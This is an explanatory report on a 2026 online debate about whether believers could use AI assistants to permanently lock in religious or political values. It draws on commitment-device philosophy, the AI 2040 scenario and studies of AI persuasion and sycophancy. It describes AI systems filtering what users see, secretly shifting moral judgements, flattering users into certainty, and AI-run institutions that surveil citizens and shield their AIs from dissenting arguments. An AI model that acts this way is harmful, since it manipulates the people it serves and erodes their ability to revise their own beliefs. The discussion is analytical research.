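# Whether religious and ideological groups must foresee the singularity to lock in their values with AI

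## The question and how it arose

A believer could ask a capable AI assistant to "keep me faithful to X", where X is a creed, a church or a political doctrine. The assistant might then choose what the believer reads, meet each doubt with the tradition's best answer, and warn against friendships or courses of study that tend to lead people to leave. If it did this well for the rest of the believer's life, their faith might never change again. In July 2026, a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who work on AI risk, produced two opposed views of how far this could go. One was that only believers who deliberately plan for a future shaped by AI would fix their values permanently in this way, and that there are few such believers. The other was that the practice would spread through whole religions and movements without anyone planning for the long term.

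### The terms

Value lock-in is a state in which a person's or group's values have become extremely hard to change for a very long time, possibly forever. It comes in degrees, but ordinary commitment to one's values falls well short of it. For example, a woman who keeps the faith she was born into until she dies could have left it at any point, and her children may still leave it.

The singularity is the period when AI surpasses human ability in every area and change becomes very fast. Many people who expect it also think that choices made around that time could last, because powerful AI could enforce them and because people may then be dividing up resources far beyond the Earth. In the exchange, being "strategic about the singularity" means understanding this and acting on it.

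An intent-aligned assistant is an AI that competently tries to do what its user wants, whether or not that is wise. If a believer tells it to guard a creed, it will do so, and it need not check whether the believer would still choose that creed after ten years of study. So making AI obedient to its users, which most people would count as good news, also makes the believer's request easier to carry out.

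A commitment device is anything that makes it hard or impossible to depart later from what one values now. Examples include monastic vows and savings accounts that penalise early withdrawal. Economists have studied the milder kinds. David Laibson (2015) reported that usually only a minority of experimental subjects choose to commit themselves, and that they rarely agree to pay much for it.

At first, "Keep me faithful to X" is only a standing instruction, which the user can withdraw by telling the assistant to stop. It becomes a commitment device to the extent that stopping becomes hard, for instance because the assistant is good at talking the user out of it or because the user's congregation would notice. The extreme case is an irrevocable commitment, which the person bound by it can no longer undo.

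### The scenario behind the dispute

The exchange took place in the comments on *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A* that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The same group of forecasters wrote the earlier scenario *AI 2027*. They present Plan A as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In a summary of an interview with the group, Rodriguez and Cox report that the forecasters give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

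In the scenario, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond any human mind) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the text, describes how the deal works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together in steps, pausing in the mid-2030s at roughly the ability of the best human experts. Those AIs spend the following years working out how to make stronger AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once everyone is confident of the result, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi (2026) dates the start of the singularity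 "in earnest" to that handover.

In Alexander's account, the AIs of the 2030s are available to everyone in the world, so a believer could instruct an expert-level assistant to protect a creed several years before any superintelligence exists. The plan also lets different AIs have different values, so such an assistant would be an ordinary product. Astral Codex Ten describes the likely outcome as each country either implanting its own values in its AIs or leaving the choice to companies and individuals, with the AIs bargaining over any conflicts.

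The epilogue and a supplement on the government of space provoked the dispute. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange. In the epilogue, every person receives a tradable claim on a share of space. A critical post, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, objects that the rich would buy up other people's galaxies and that one decade's wealth distribution would become permanent. The same post mentions softer variants suggested in the supplement, such as a waiting period before anyone may sell, or releasing a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium.

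Holders can largely do what they like with their share, within a short list of universal rules. The commenters cite bans on slavery and torture. These rules would need enforcing across distances at which news of a violation could take millions of years to arrive. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a fuller proposal and grants that it would be "a lock-in event", since a badly chosen code could shut off moral progress. Under the proposal, the nightwatchman would prevent only a few grave harms and otherwise let each colony govern itself. A colony of believers would therefore seem to be free to keep its beliefs.

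*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise that property rights will survive the singularity, calling it a huge failure of imagination. If that is correct, nobody will own a galaxy, and the arithmetic of shares will be irrelevant. The example of the believer and the assistant would still hold, because it doesn't depend on property in space.

### The exchange

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement began with the market for claims. Giving everyone on Earth something like a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood that market, the reader argued, and there would not be enough money on the planet to buy out more than a small minority, even of people with little interest in what happens in their slice. Most holders would therefore keep what they got. And about a quarter of the world is Muslim, the comment went on, while many more people are religious fundamentalists of other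 sorts or given to some secular fanaticism. The reader doubted that passing large fractions of the universe to such people was a good idea. (The comment runs together belonging to a religion and being dogmatic about it. How many adherents would actually want their beliefs held fixed is one of the things in dispute.)

The first answer was that the rules would prohibit slavery and torture, and might include some right of exit so that people born into a colony could leave it. A rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. But according to the same answer, with or without such a rule, a region's starting creed would matter little compared with trillions of years of cultural evolution. The objector replied that the rules are vague and fall far short of what is needed, and that the value lost in those regions would still be enormous.

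In a further reply, a commenter defended the arrangement on two grounds. First, the commenter described the alternative as "all out memetic war for the future", in which every ideology tries to capture everything. Europe's religious wars are the obvious precedent, and the commenter observed that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other settlements people have tried. Second, the commenter would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same form of dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, or even a few hundred.

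The expectation that creeds will drift comes from a past in which only people kept them intact, and parents forgot things, clergy disagreed, and children moved to the city. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI and philosophy who has elsewhere called morality "in large part a status game", raised the possibility that AI will change this. Dai asked what in the scenario prevents AI-powered lock-in, for example through people telling intent-aligned AIs "keep me faithful to X" as part of a competition to signal virtue or loyalty.

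The commenter conceded in reply that some of this will happen, but gave several reasons for not worrying much. Lock-in of this kind requires a "weird combination" in which a person is strategic about the singularity, believes in a religious orthodoxy, and as a result wants not to evolve at all over time. Given the limits on who would opt in, the commenter expected the result to cover "a pretty small share" of the reachable universe. Even where lock-in occurred, the commenter thought, people under enforced belief in Islam or most comparable faiths would probably still find ways to create good and beautiful forms of life over a billion years. Finally, there might be global rules, such as a ban on permanent commitments by anyone without some awareness of what they were giving up.

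The rejoinder challenged the word "strategic". The commenter argued that once an assistant can competently keep someone faithful, someone among the billions of religious believers is bound to ask for it. The practice then spreads through imitation, as people copy others, especially when those others are respected or numerous, and through competitive signalling, as people try to appear at least as devout as their rivals for standing. The commenter compared this to an older "tech" for enforcing faith, the doctrine of hell for non-believers. The comparison works only if that doctrine could spread without the people who passed it on having a theory of how it would preserve their religion over the centuries. The commenter concluded that nothing in the process seems to require anyone to be strategic, and asked, "What am I missing?"

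No one answered that question directly. The original objector returned to the topic of AI-powered lock-in, crediting Dai with raising it, and said it seemed like the default outcome, especially among fundamentalists, whose communities often encourage them never to put themselves in a position to question their faith. The objector thought the best case would be to hand decisions to an obviously aligned superintelligence, but conceded that this was less feasible politically.

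Commenters in the thread also discussed coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An assistant built on that principle might decline to protect a believer's creed if the believer would give it up on reflection. The commenters disagreed about how the principle should work. One reported a common worry that a version of oneself with a thousand more years of thought might be too alien to defer to, and preferred an AI that does what one's future self would do when trying to help the present self. A devout user might well have the same worry, and feel it more strongly.

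### The two positions

The foresight view, as this report calls it, is that permanent lock-in through AI requires people who are orthodox, think strategically about the singularity, and want their values never to change. On this view, such people are rare, so creeds will keep drifting and only a small part of the future will be fixed.

On the spread view, an AI assistant that can keep its user faithful is enough to start lock-in, because some believer will use it and others will follow, either in imitation or to protect their standing. Many short-sighted choices could then add up to lock-in for a large part of humanity.

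Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as locked in. The foresight view is about values that never change, while the rejoinder is about how a practice spreads, and a practice can be widespread for a generation and then fall out of use. So it matters whether a standing instruction that millions of people could withdraw tends to become one they can't, and whether anyone has to intend that for it to happen. Both sides also assume that an AI can keep a person's beliefs steady against doubt, argument and experience.

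The spread view also depends on believers copying one another in this practice, which is more intrusive than most, and on rivalry over devotion outweighing embarrassment, expense and distrust of machines. The foresight view depends on how far opting in would be limited, both by how many people wanted this for themselves and by whether governments, AI companies or religious authorities allowed it. Both views also require an estimate of the number of people involved, since "a pretty small share" of the reachable universe might still contain more people than have ever lived.

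## What it takes for values to be locked in

Whether anyone's values are locked in depends on how tightly an arrangement holds each person, and for how long.

### From habit to enforcement

Take a woman whose parents brought her up Catholic. Her faith could rest on any of the following.

1. Habit. She goes to Mass on Sundays because she always has. If she moved to a town without a church, she might simply stop.
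2. A belief maintained with help. When something she reads troubles her, she takes it to her priest or to a chatbot and usually comes away reassured. She has to ask every time.
3. A standing instruction. She tells her AI assistant once to keep her faithful, and it carries on until she tells it to stop.
4. An irrevocable commitment. She gives her brother the only password that can change the instruction, and he promises never to use it. She can no longer undo the arrangement herself.
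5. An institution that enforces values on successors. Her parish sets up a school, a trust fund and a staff of AI tutors to raise each new generation in the same creed. The trust pays nothing to anyone who leaves.

Habit and occasional help fall well short of lock-in, since people who rely on them to keep their faith often lose it. The clearest case of lock-in is an institution that enforces values, provided that it lasts. Most such institutions have not lasted, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. An irrevocable commitment fixes one person's values for life if the assistant works well. This is a limited form of lock-in, since it now lasts only some decades, but it would become lock-in in the full sense if medicine greatly extended lives.

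The standing instruction is the difficult case, and it is also what the believers in the dispute would ask for. Whether it counts as lock-in depends partly on the definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer a definition based on prediction, in which a feature of the world is locked in once an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would see a much narrower range of ways it might turn out in the long run than before. They avoid Ord's version because it depends on who is able to make the change, and it is hard to say whether beings designed to dislike a change are able to make it.

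A believer under a standing instruction can say "stop" at any time, so nothing is locked in by Ord's test. But if a well-informed observer would bet heavily that she never will, her values are locked in by the predictive test.

An acknowledged weakness of the predictive test is that it treats a rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to an argument. A lifelong Quaker who has read all the objections is predictable too. When an AI assistant supports a woman's faith, one way to tell steadiness from lock-in is to ask what would happen if the assistant went silent for five years. If her faith would probably survive, she is just steady in her beliefs. If she would probably lose it, the assistant is holding it in place, and "extremely hard to change" is a fair description of her belief even though she is formally free to drop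 it.

### When the wish to leave disappears

A person leaves only if she can and wants to. The standing instruction doesn't stop the woman from leaving, since she can cancel it in a sentence. But an assistant that does its job well will answer her doubts before they grow, so she may never want to cancel it. Her freedom to cancel is a weaker safeguard the more competent the assistant is.

Writers on self-binding have mostly considered a different situation. In the lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes people who know they will choose differently when the time comes and would settle the matter in advance if they could. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and survive. The ropes restrain him but don't stop him from wanting to go to the Sirens.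 His rowers have wax in their ears and never hear the song. A good AI assistant would work more like the wax, which keeps the desire from arising.

Jon Elster, the social theorist who did most to develop the comparison, set out five conditions for binding oneself in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Rothwell (2025) explains in *Ulysses Rebound* that a person must act now in order to make a later decision more likely. The act must start a process in the outside world, so a private resolution to be strong is not enough. It must also meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it, and it must be something the person does rather than lets happen. "Keep me faithful" meets these four conditions.

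Elster's other condition is that if the act changes the person's later options, it must remove at least one of them. The instruction meets this condition even though the woman can still leave the Church, because she has given up the option of leaving without an argument from an expert who knows her very well. Elster similarly counted telling one's friends about giving up cigarettes as a form of binding. Smoking remains possible afterwards, but not without sarcastic comments. His list of methods also included avoiding certain signals and changing one's own preferences. He thought the most important methods were probably changing one's preferences and adding social penalties for lapsing, since making an action physically impossible is usually too burdensome.

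So an instruction she could cancel may still bind her. Whether it binds her permanently is less clear, because people cancel things for reasons other than doubt. She might get tired of a machine vetting her friends. Her bishop might preach that faith kept by software is worthless, or she might change phones and forget to set the instruction up again. Asking an intent-aligned assistant to guard her faith doesn't clearly authorize it to stop her from cancelling her subscription, and without the assistant her beliefs are as open to change as anyone's.

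Even rare accidents of this kind add up over long periods. If they end 1% of instructions each year, about 55% survive for sixty years. If they end 0.1% each year, 94% survive for sixty years but only 37% for a thousand. So if AI can steady beliefs as well as both sides assume, a good assistant might keep a faith unchanged for an ordinary lifetime, but accidents at these rates would rule out anything much longer.

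The arrangement may become harder to undo in the meantime, though. A believer with no wish to leave thinks she gives up little by handing her brother the password. Suppose that each year a fraction *w* of believers cancel the instruction and a fraction *h* make it irrevocable. Ignoring deaths, about *h*/(*h* + *w*) of them eventually make it irrevocable. To use invented numbers, that is one in six if *h* is 1% and *w* is 5%. If a better assistant cuts *w* to 0.1% while *h* stays the same, it is ten in eleven. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should be expected to end up in one if it lasts long enough.

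The value of *h* is uncertain. People like to keep options they never use, and Elster grants in *Ulysses Revisited* that in most of everyday life they would rather have more options than fewer. If hardly anyone takes the extra step, the leaks will outweigh the few who do. An assistant that removes the wish to leave can thus make an instruction effectively permanent for a lifetime and make it easy to slide into tighter arrangements, but it does not by itself produce lock-in over centuries. The slide can begin without anyone intending to lock in values for that long. The woman, for example, wants to die a Catholic, as many people did long before AI.

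### A promise to an earlier self

If she does say "stop" one day, she will have wanted two different things at different times, and the assistant must choose which to act on. In the lecture *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes posing the same problem to graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

The best-known modern version is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as "his corrupted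 later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit observes that most people think someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions are cases of clouded judgement, such as addiction, extreme stress or the Sirens' song. The middle-aged nobleman is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she regards the young man she married as, in some sense, a different person who is now gone and to whom she still owes loyalty. Parfit finds that way of thinking natural enough, and suggests it may express more of the truth than simply saying the two are the same man.

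Under the general's rule, a believer achieves nothing by adding "and ignore me if I change my mind", because an assistant that follows the rule will stop when she tells it to. But a religious user can easily use both ways around the rule. Many believers already regard doubt as a temptation, and so as a kind of clouded judgement, and a convert who speaks of being born again already distinguishes between earlier and later selves. If developers let users specify in advance that a later "stop" will not count, one extra sentence turns a standing instruction into an irrevocable commitment. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* suggested a global rule on permanent commitments, which could forbid the extra sentence. The global rule would not obviously cover an ordinary instruction that the user never gets round to cancelling.

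Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if a change of ideals creates a new self, the young nobleman was giving away somebody else's inheritance. On the view of promises that Beck takes from Parfit, nobody can bind another self that way. Beck also points out that the wife will have changed over the twenty years, perhaps as much as her husband, so her obligation to keep the promise should have weakened too.

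The argument about the wife is much weaker against an artificial guardian, because a saved copy of an assistant can be exactly what it was on the day of the promise. The argument about the inheritance is, if anything, stronger, because a guardian that never changes makes it easier for a twenty-year-old to decide how a sixty-year-old lives.

### Binding other people

In 1979, Elster suggested that an electorate uses periodic elections to protect itself against its own impulsiveness. He later called this a mistake. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He adds that Ulysses, who bound himself to the mast, also put wax in the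 rowers' ears.

Elster also came to doubt whether constitutions can bind anyone at all. As Rothwell reports the argument, a person can entrust their will to something outside their control, but a society has almost nothing outside itself to entrust its will to. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, gave the example of Persian laws that even the king could not repeal, but somebody still had to hold the king to them.

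A church that resolves to keep its doctrine forever must rely on future members to carry out the resolution, and they did not make it and may not like it. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, addresses the puzzle of what could hold a political community to its commitments as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast. AI is a serious candidate because it could enforce the founders' wishes without being one of their successors.

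### How AI could hold a creed fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case that values could be locked in with AI. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that would pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One of their examples of such a value is ensuring that people revere a particular religion. They argue that lock-in would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

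The argument starts with how values are stored. Writing preserves only a little of how a person thinks. The Bible's authors, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create. An AI could question a group's founders at length about borderline cases. If it becomes possible to emulate human brains on computers, later generations could consult the founders themselves.

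Digital records need not decay. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption over a certain period. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 0.03%, and with five to about 0.001%. A fire or earthquake could destroy several nearby copies at once, so the copies must be far apart for their risks to be independent. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

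To apply a stored creed to a new situation, the institution starts several fresh copies of the stored mind, briefs them and asks each for a ruling. Because a briefing can slant the answer, it gives the copies the evidence and arguments in different orders and compares their rulings. AIs that learn a great deal on the job might drift away from the original values, so the institution resets them often and has copies that have learned less supervise them. If some argument keeps turning loyal copies disloyal, the institution can keep its AIs from encountering it. This could preserve even a value system that would not withstand reflection, because nobody would reflect on it.

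The institution must also prevent people who do not share its values from overturning them. Past regimes depended on soldiers and officials who could defect, and on leaders who died. It is unclear how much the deaths mattered. Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but in an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. AIs loyal to the institution could do all the essential jobs and, if necessary, watch every citizen. This part of the argument assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space.

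They find the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that developers can give AIs the intended values and keep those values from changing, since nobody can list every possible source of drift.

Most households and congregations could meet only some of these assumptions.

| What the argument assumes | A household | A congregation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Yes, if companies sell it | Yes, if companies sell it |
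| AI that reliably holds the intended values | Relies on the developer | Can do some testing, but still relies on the developer |
| Exact copies, kept safe | Easy for the creed; hard for the AI unless the family can run its own copy | Easier, with copies at several sites |
| Fresh copies to rule on new cases and check the others | In a simple form | Yes, at some expense |
| A lasting drive to survive and keep control | Weak, since families scatter | Stronger |
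| Military and economic dominance | No | No |

Getting the right values into the AI is harder for a small group than for the dominant institution in the argument. That institution could ban competing AIs and use slow, expensive methods to make sure its own AI had the right values. A congregation cannot ban competing AIs. It would use what is on the market, and it might have to accept a different model when the developer retired the old one.

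Much of the million-year claim depends on dominance, which no small group can achieve. Without it, a group is open to outside interference. A court can remove a child from a household, a government can outlaw the tutor, and a sceptical cousin can visit. But a group needs dominance only if others would interfere. If the nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes kept outsiders away from a religious colony, the colony would be protected without having to be dominant.

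Finnveden and colleagues also suspect that stability may take less effort than their scheme suggests. Values might stabilize by default if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer died of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no set of values had a competitive advantage. A congregation could not bring about these conditions by itself, but it could be affected by them without having planned for them.

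### Hard cases

Suppose that the instruction lapses every New Year unless the believer renews it. If she forgets, she is free of it, but the assistant has had all year to influence her decision. Renewal tests her own view only if the assistant stops influencing her for longer than an afternoon beforehand. Otherwise, renewal could gradually become a formality. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process on a larger scale, in which an institution secures itself for a few decades and uses that time to secure itself for a few centuries, with no sharp point at which its values become locked in.

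A child whose parents give the instruction on her behalf has not opted in. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that one limit on parents' power is whether the child will eventually come to see that they were right. Elster replied, in a passage that Rothwell quotes, that virtually any scheme of education could be extended until it produced its own justification. A grown daughter's gratitude to her AI tutor is therefore poor evidence that the tutor did well by her, and her staying in the faith doesn't show that she would have joined it. Rothwell argues against Elster that people can have commitments they never chose, so she may still be bound.

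Lock-in depends largely on who controls the assistant once the daughter grows up. If control passes to her, she is in the same position as someone who gave the instruction herself, though with less experience of alternatives. If her parents keep control, or have arranged for the tutor to raise her children too, the household has become a small institution that enforces values on successors, but it would still lack the means to keep the rest of the world out.

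Someone else might ask an AI assistant to keep them faithful to whatever the pope teaches, or to the current line of a political party. Only their deference would then be fixed, and the content of their beliefs could change overnight. In the terms of *AGI and Lock-in*, this arrangement is stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. As long as popes differ from their predecessors, the follower's other values will keep changing. A pope who disapproved of such assistants could even end the practice by saying so, since a faithful assistant would have to help its user give it up. But if the authority asked an assistant to guard the authority's own orthodoxy, the values of everyone who deferred to it would stop changing too.

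If a papal succession were disputed, the assistant would have to decide who the true pope was. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a similar point about a drinker who gives a friend the car keys. As Rothwell recounts it, the arrangement depends on the friend's judgement, so the drinker does not fully control what happens later.

The words of a written creed can stay the same while the values they express change. Christian teaching long condemned usury, which meant lending money at interest. Most Christians now take the word to mean charging too much interest. A church could have kept repeating the same condemnation and ended up with a different view of banking. Finnveden and colleagues consider this an especially difficult source of drift, because goals are defined using other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts shift. Their remedy is the stored mind,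 which would still know what the founders meant. An ordinary family's assistant would have no stored mind to consult. It would interpret the creed largely according to its training, and a new version of the model might interpret the same words a little differently without the family noticing.

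## Whether AI can keep a person's beliefs steady

Both sides of the dispute assume that an AI assistant could keep a person's beliefs steady. But talking someone out of a belief, making them surer of one they already hold, and keeping a belief from changing for decades are separate abilities. Researchers have measured the power to change beliefs many times and the power to strengthen them in a handful of experiments. A believer who says "keep me faithful" is asking for help that lasts decades, and none of the experiments ran nearly long enough to test that.

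### Filters, novels and tutors

An assistant could do a good deal to keep a person's beliefs steady without persuading her of anything. If the Catholic woman lets it manage her phone, it can replace an atheist's podcast in her recommendations with a better Catholic one.

In 2025, an AI safety researcher argued that AI would make this kind of isolation easy, and would also make the outside world frightening enough for people to want it. The researcher assumed that several better-known disasters had not happened: AIs do broadly what people want, no individual or small group has seized power, and people share the proceeds of AI widely enough that nobody needs a job. The researcher also assumed that governments keep roughly today's rules on closed communities, neither forcing AIs to show users a range of views nor letting people seal themselves off completely.

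Parents who want to raise their children in a creed now have to check every book and website, find a curriculum for each subject, and live near enough families who share their beliefs, and they still miss a lot. An AI could write them ten thousand novels that reflect their values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It could also teach their children university-level calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children send. The biggest drawback of living in an enclave is losing opportunities such as qualifications and useful contacts, which matter less once nobody works for a living.

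Life outside would meanwhile grow more dangerous. Swindlers already find it worthwhile to study very rich people individually, and cheap AI labour would make it worthwhile to study everyone. A stranger who flirts with you might be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing. The researcher thinks parents in that world would be right to fear unfiltered contact, and also expects most people to care more about keeping a belief central to their identity than about believing what they would if they were better informed. A devout Christian whose AI said the faith was unfounded would switch to one that disagreed.

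This argument concerns what AI could produce, and it includes no measurements of how well those products would keep anyone's beliefs steady. It is most convincing about children, because parents already choose much of what their children read, while adults would have to keep agreeing to the filter. The argument also depends heavily on its assumption about work, since an accountant with secular colleagues can't stay behind a filter for forty hours a week.

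Filters do little to prevent doubts that start inside the faith. The woman's child might fall ill and her prayers seem to go unanswered, or the newspapers might turn out to be right about her bishop. An assistant that watches her messages and searches might notice the doubt within minutes, but it would still have to work out how to respond.

### Answering a doubt

A new doubt is itself a belief, so removing it means changing a person's mind, which AI is good at. Early evidence came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024). Researchers asked people to explain a conspiracy theory they believed, then gave the explanation to an AI and told it to argue them out of the theory. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. In a later experiment, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*,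 belief fell by about 12% for conspiracy theories and 6% for other poorly supported beliefs. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert made no detectable difference. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the method on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often have deep ties to religious and ethnic identity, and it again reduced belief substantially in an experiment with 1,224 Americans.

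In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation took nine minutes and moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.

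Human experts are less persuasive than AI in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can produce in a short time. On this evidence, a parish priest would have trouble matching it in a text chat, though the study did not compare AI with priests on theology.

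AI persuades people mainly with facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested different instructions for an AI arguing against conspiracy theories, and only telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counter-argument clearly weakened the effect. In the 2025 political study, persuasion also rose with the number of checkable claims the AI made, whereas giving it personal information about the user added less than half a point. This is some evidence against the idea that an assistant would keep a believer's views steady because it knows her so well. However, the AIs in that study had only an opinion, a short explanation and some demographic details for each user, while a real assistant might have years of her messages.

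A guardian of the faith therefore needs plenty of material that at least looks like evidence. It may have that for doubts about when the gospels were written or how the Crusaders behaved, but less for doubts about why God allows children to suffer. "It's a mystery" is a traditional reply, but it may be a bad one. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that adults lost confidence in religious beliefs when an expert they trusted called the mechanism behind those beliefs a mystery. When AI models simulated the same adults, the models' religious confidence stayed steady. A developer who tested a guardian on simulated believers could therefore wrongly conclude that it worked.

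### Making a believer surer

Most of the time a believer has no doubts, and the assistant's task is to keep it that way. The closest experiments concern sycophantic chatbots, which agree with their users too readily. Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four AI models. Some participants discussed a contested issue, such as gun control or abortion, with a chatbot that affirmed their view, others talked to one that challenged it, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for most of the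 change in attitudes, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased. A believer might therefore use a flattering AI to guard her beliefs for years without feeling that it was influencing her.

Similar effects appear outside politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that one conversation with a flattering AI about a personal conflict left people more certain they had been in the right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule, and agreeable feedback made them more confident but no closer to finding it.

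However, a flattering AI supports what the user believes now, and those beliefs can change. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, gave 20 models messages from a simulated person who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism. No model actively campaigned for a change of faith, but most leaned towards encouraging whatever move the user proposed, while Anthropic's models leaned towards discouraging it. An agreeable chatbot might therefore make a Catholic surer of her faith while she is content with it, and surer that she should leave if she later becomes unhappy. To keep her faithful, an assistant would have to follow an earlier instruction to do so even when she now wanted to leave.

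It may also be easier to pull people away from a view than to push them further into it. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a study in Nature in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that backed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the AI backed rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and the effect was larger among opponents than among existing supporters. This could be partly because someone who already rates their support at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Devout believers are often near the top of the scale too. For them, no change would be a success, but these experiments can't show whether an assistant kept a belief steady or it would have stayed steady anyway.

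### Preparing for the other side's arguments

A careful tutor would show a believer weak versions of the objections to her faith, with replies, before she met them elsewhere. Psychologists call this inoculation. Recent experiments with chatbots tested the simpler measure of warning people about the source.

The evidence is mixed on whether warning people about an AI makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, in which a chatbot persuaded them less when they knew it was trying to. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when researchers had led them to think it was politically biased. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable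 difference. Perhaps warnings matter less when someone is given a lot of specific evidence about a specific claim.

A guardian AI could easily tell its user that every secular AI is biased against her church. Many believers would probably find this plausible, since people already tend to regard a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased. The warning might reduce the effect of outside AIs' arguments without eliminating it. Combining warnings with prepared replies to those arguments might work better.

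### From minutes to decades

Most of the conversations in these studies lasted only minutes. When researchers followed up with some participants later, the effects had often faded.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong discussed moral cases with a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards harsher or milder judgements. The shifts in their judgements were as large two weeks later. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service for a much longer experiment. Before the main part, they asked some users to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a positive view of it, and checked their opinions again three weeks later.

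| Experiment | What the AI changed | Time until the last check | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | Nearly all |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | Two weeks | All, among only 47 people |
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
| The Nature study, in Vargiu and Nai | Support for a candidate | One month | About a third |
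| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on political issues | One month | 36 to 42% |

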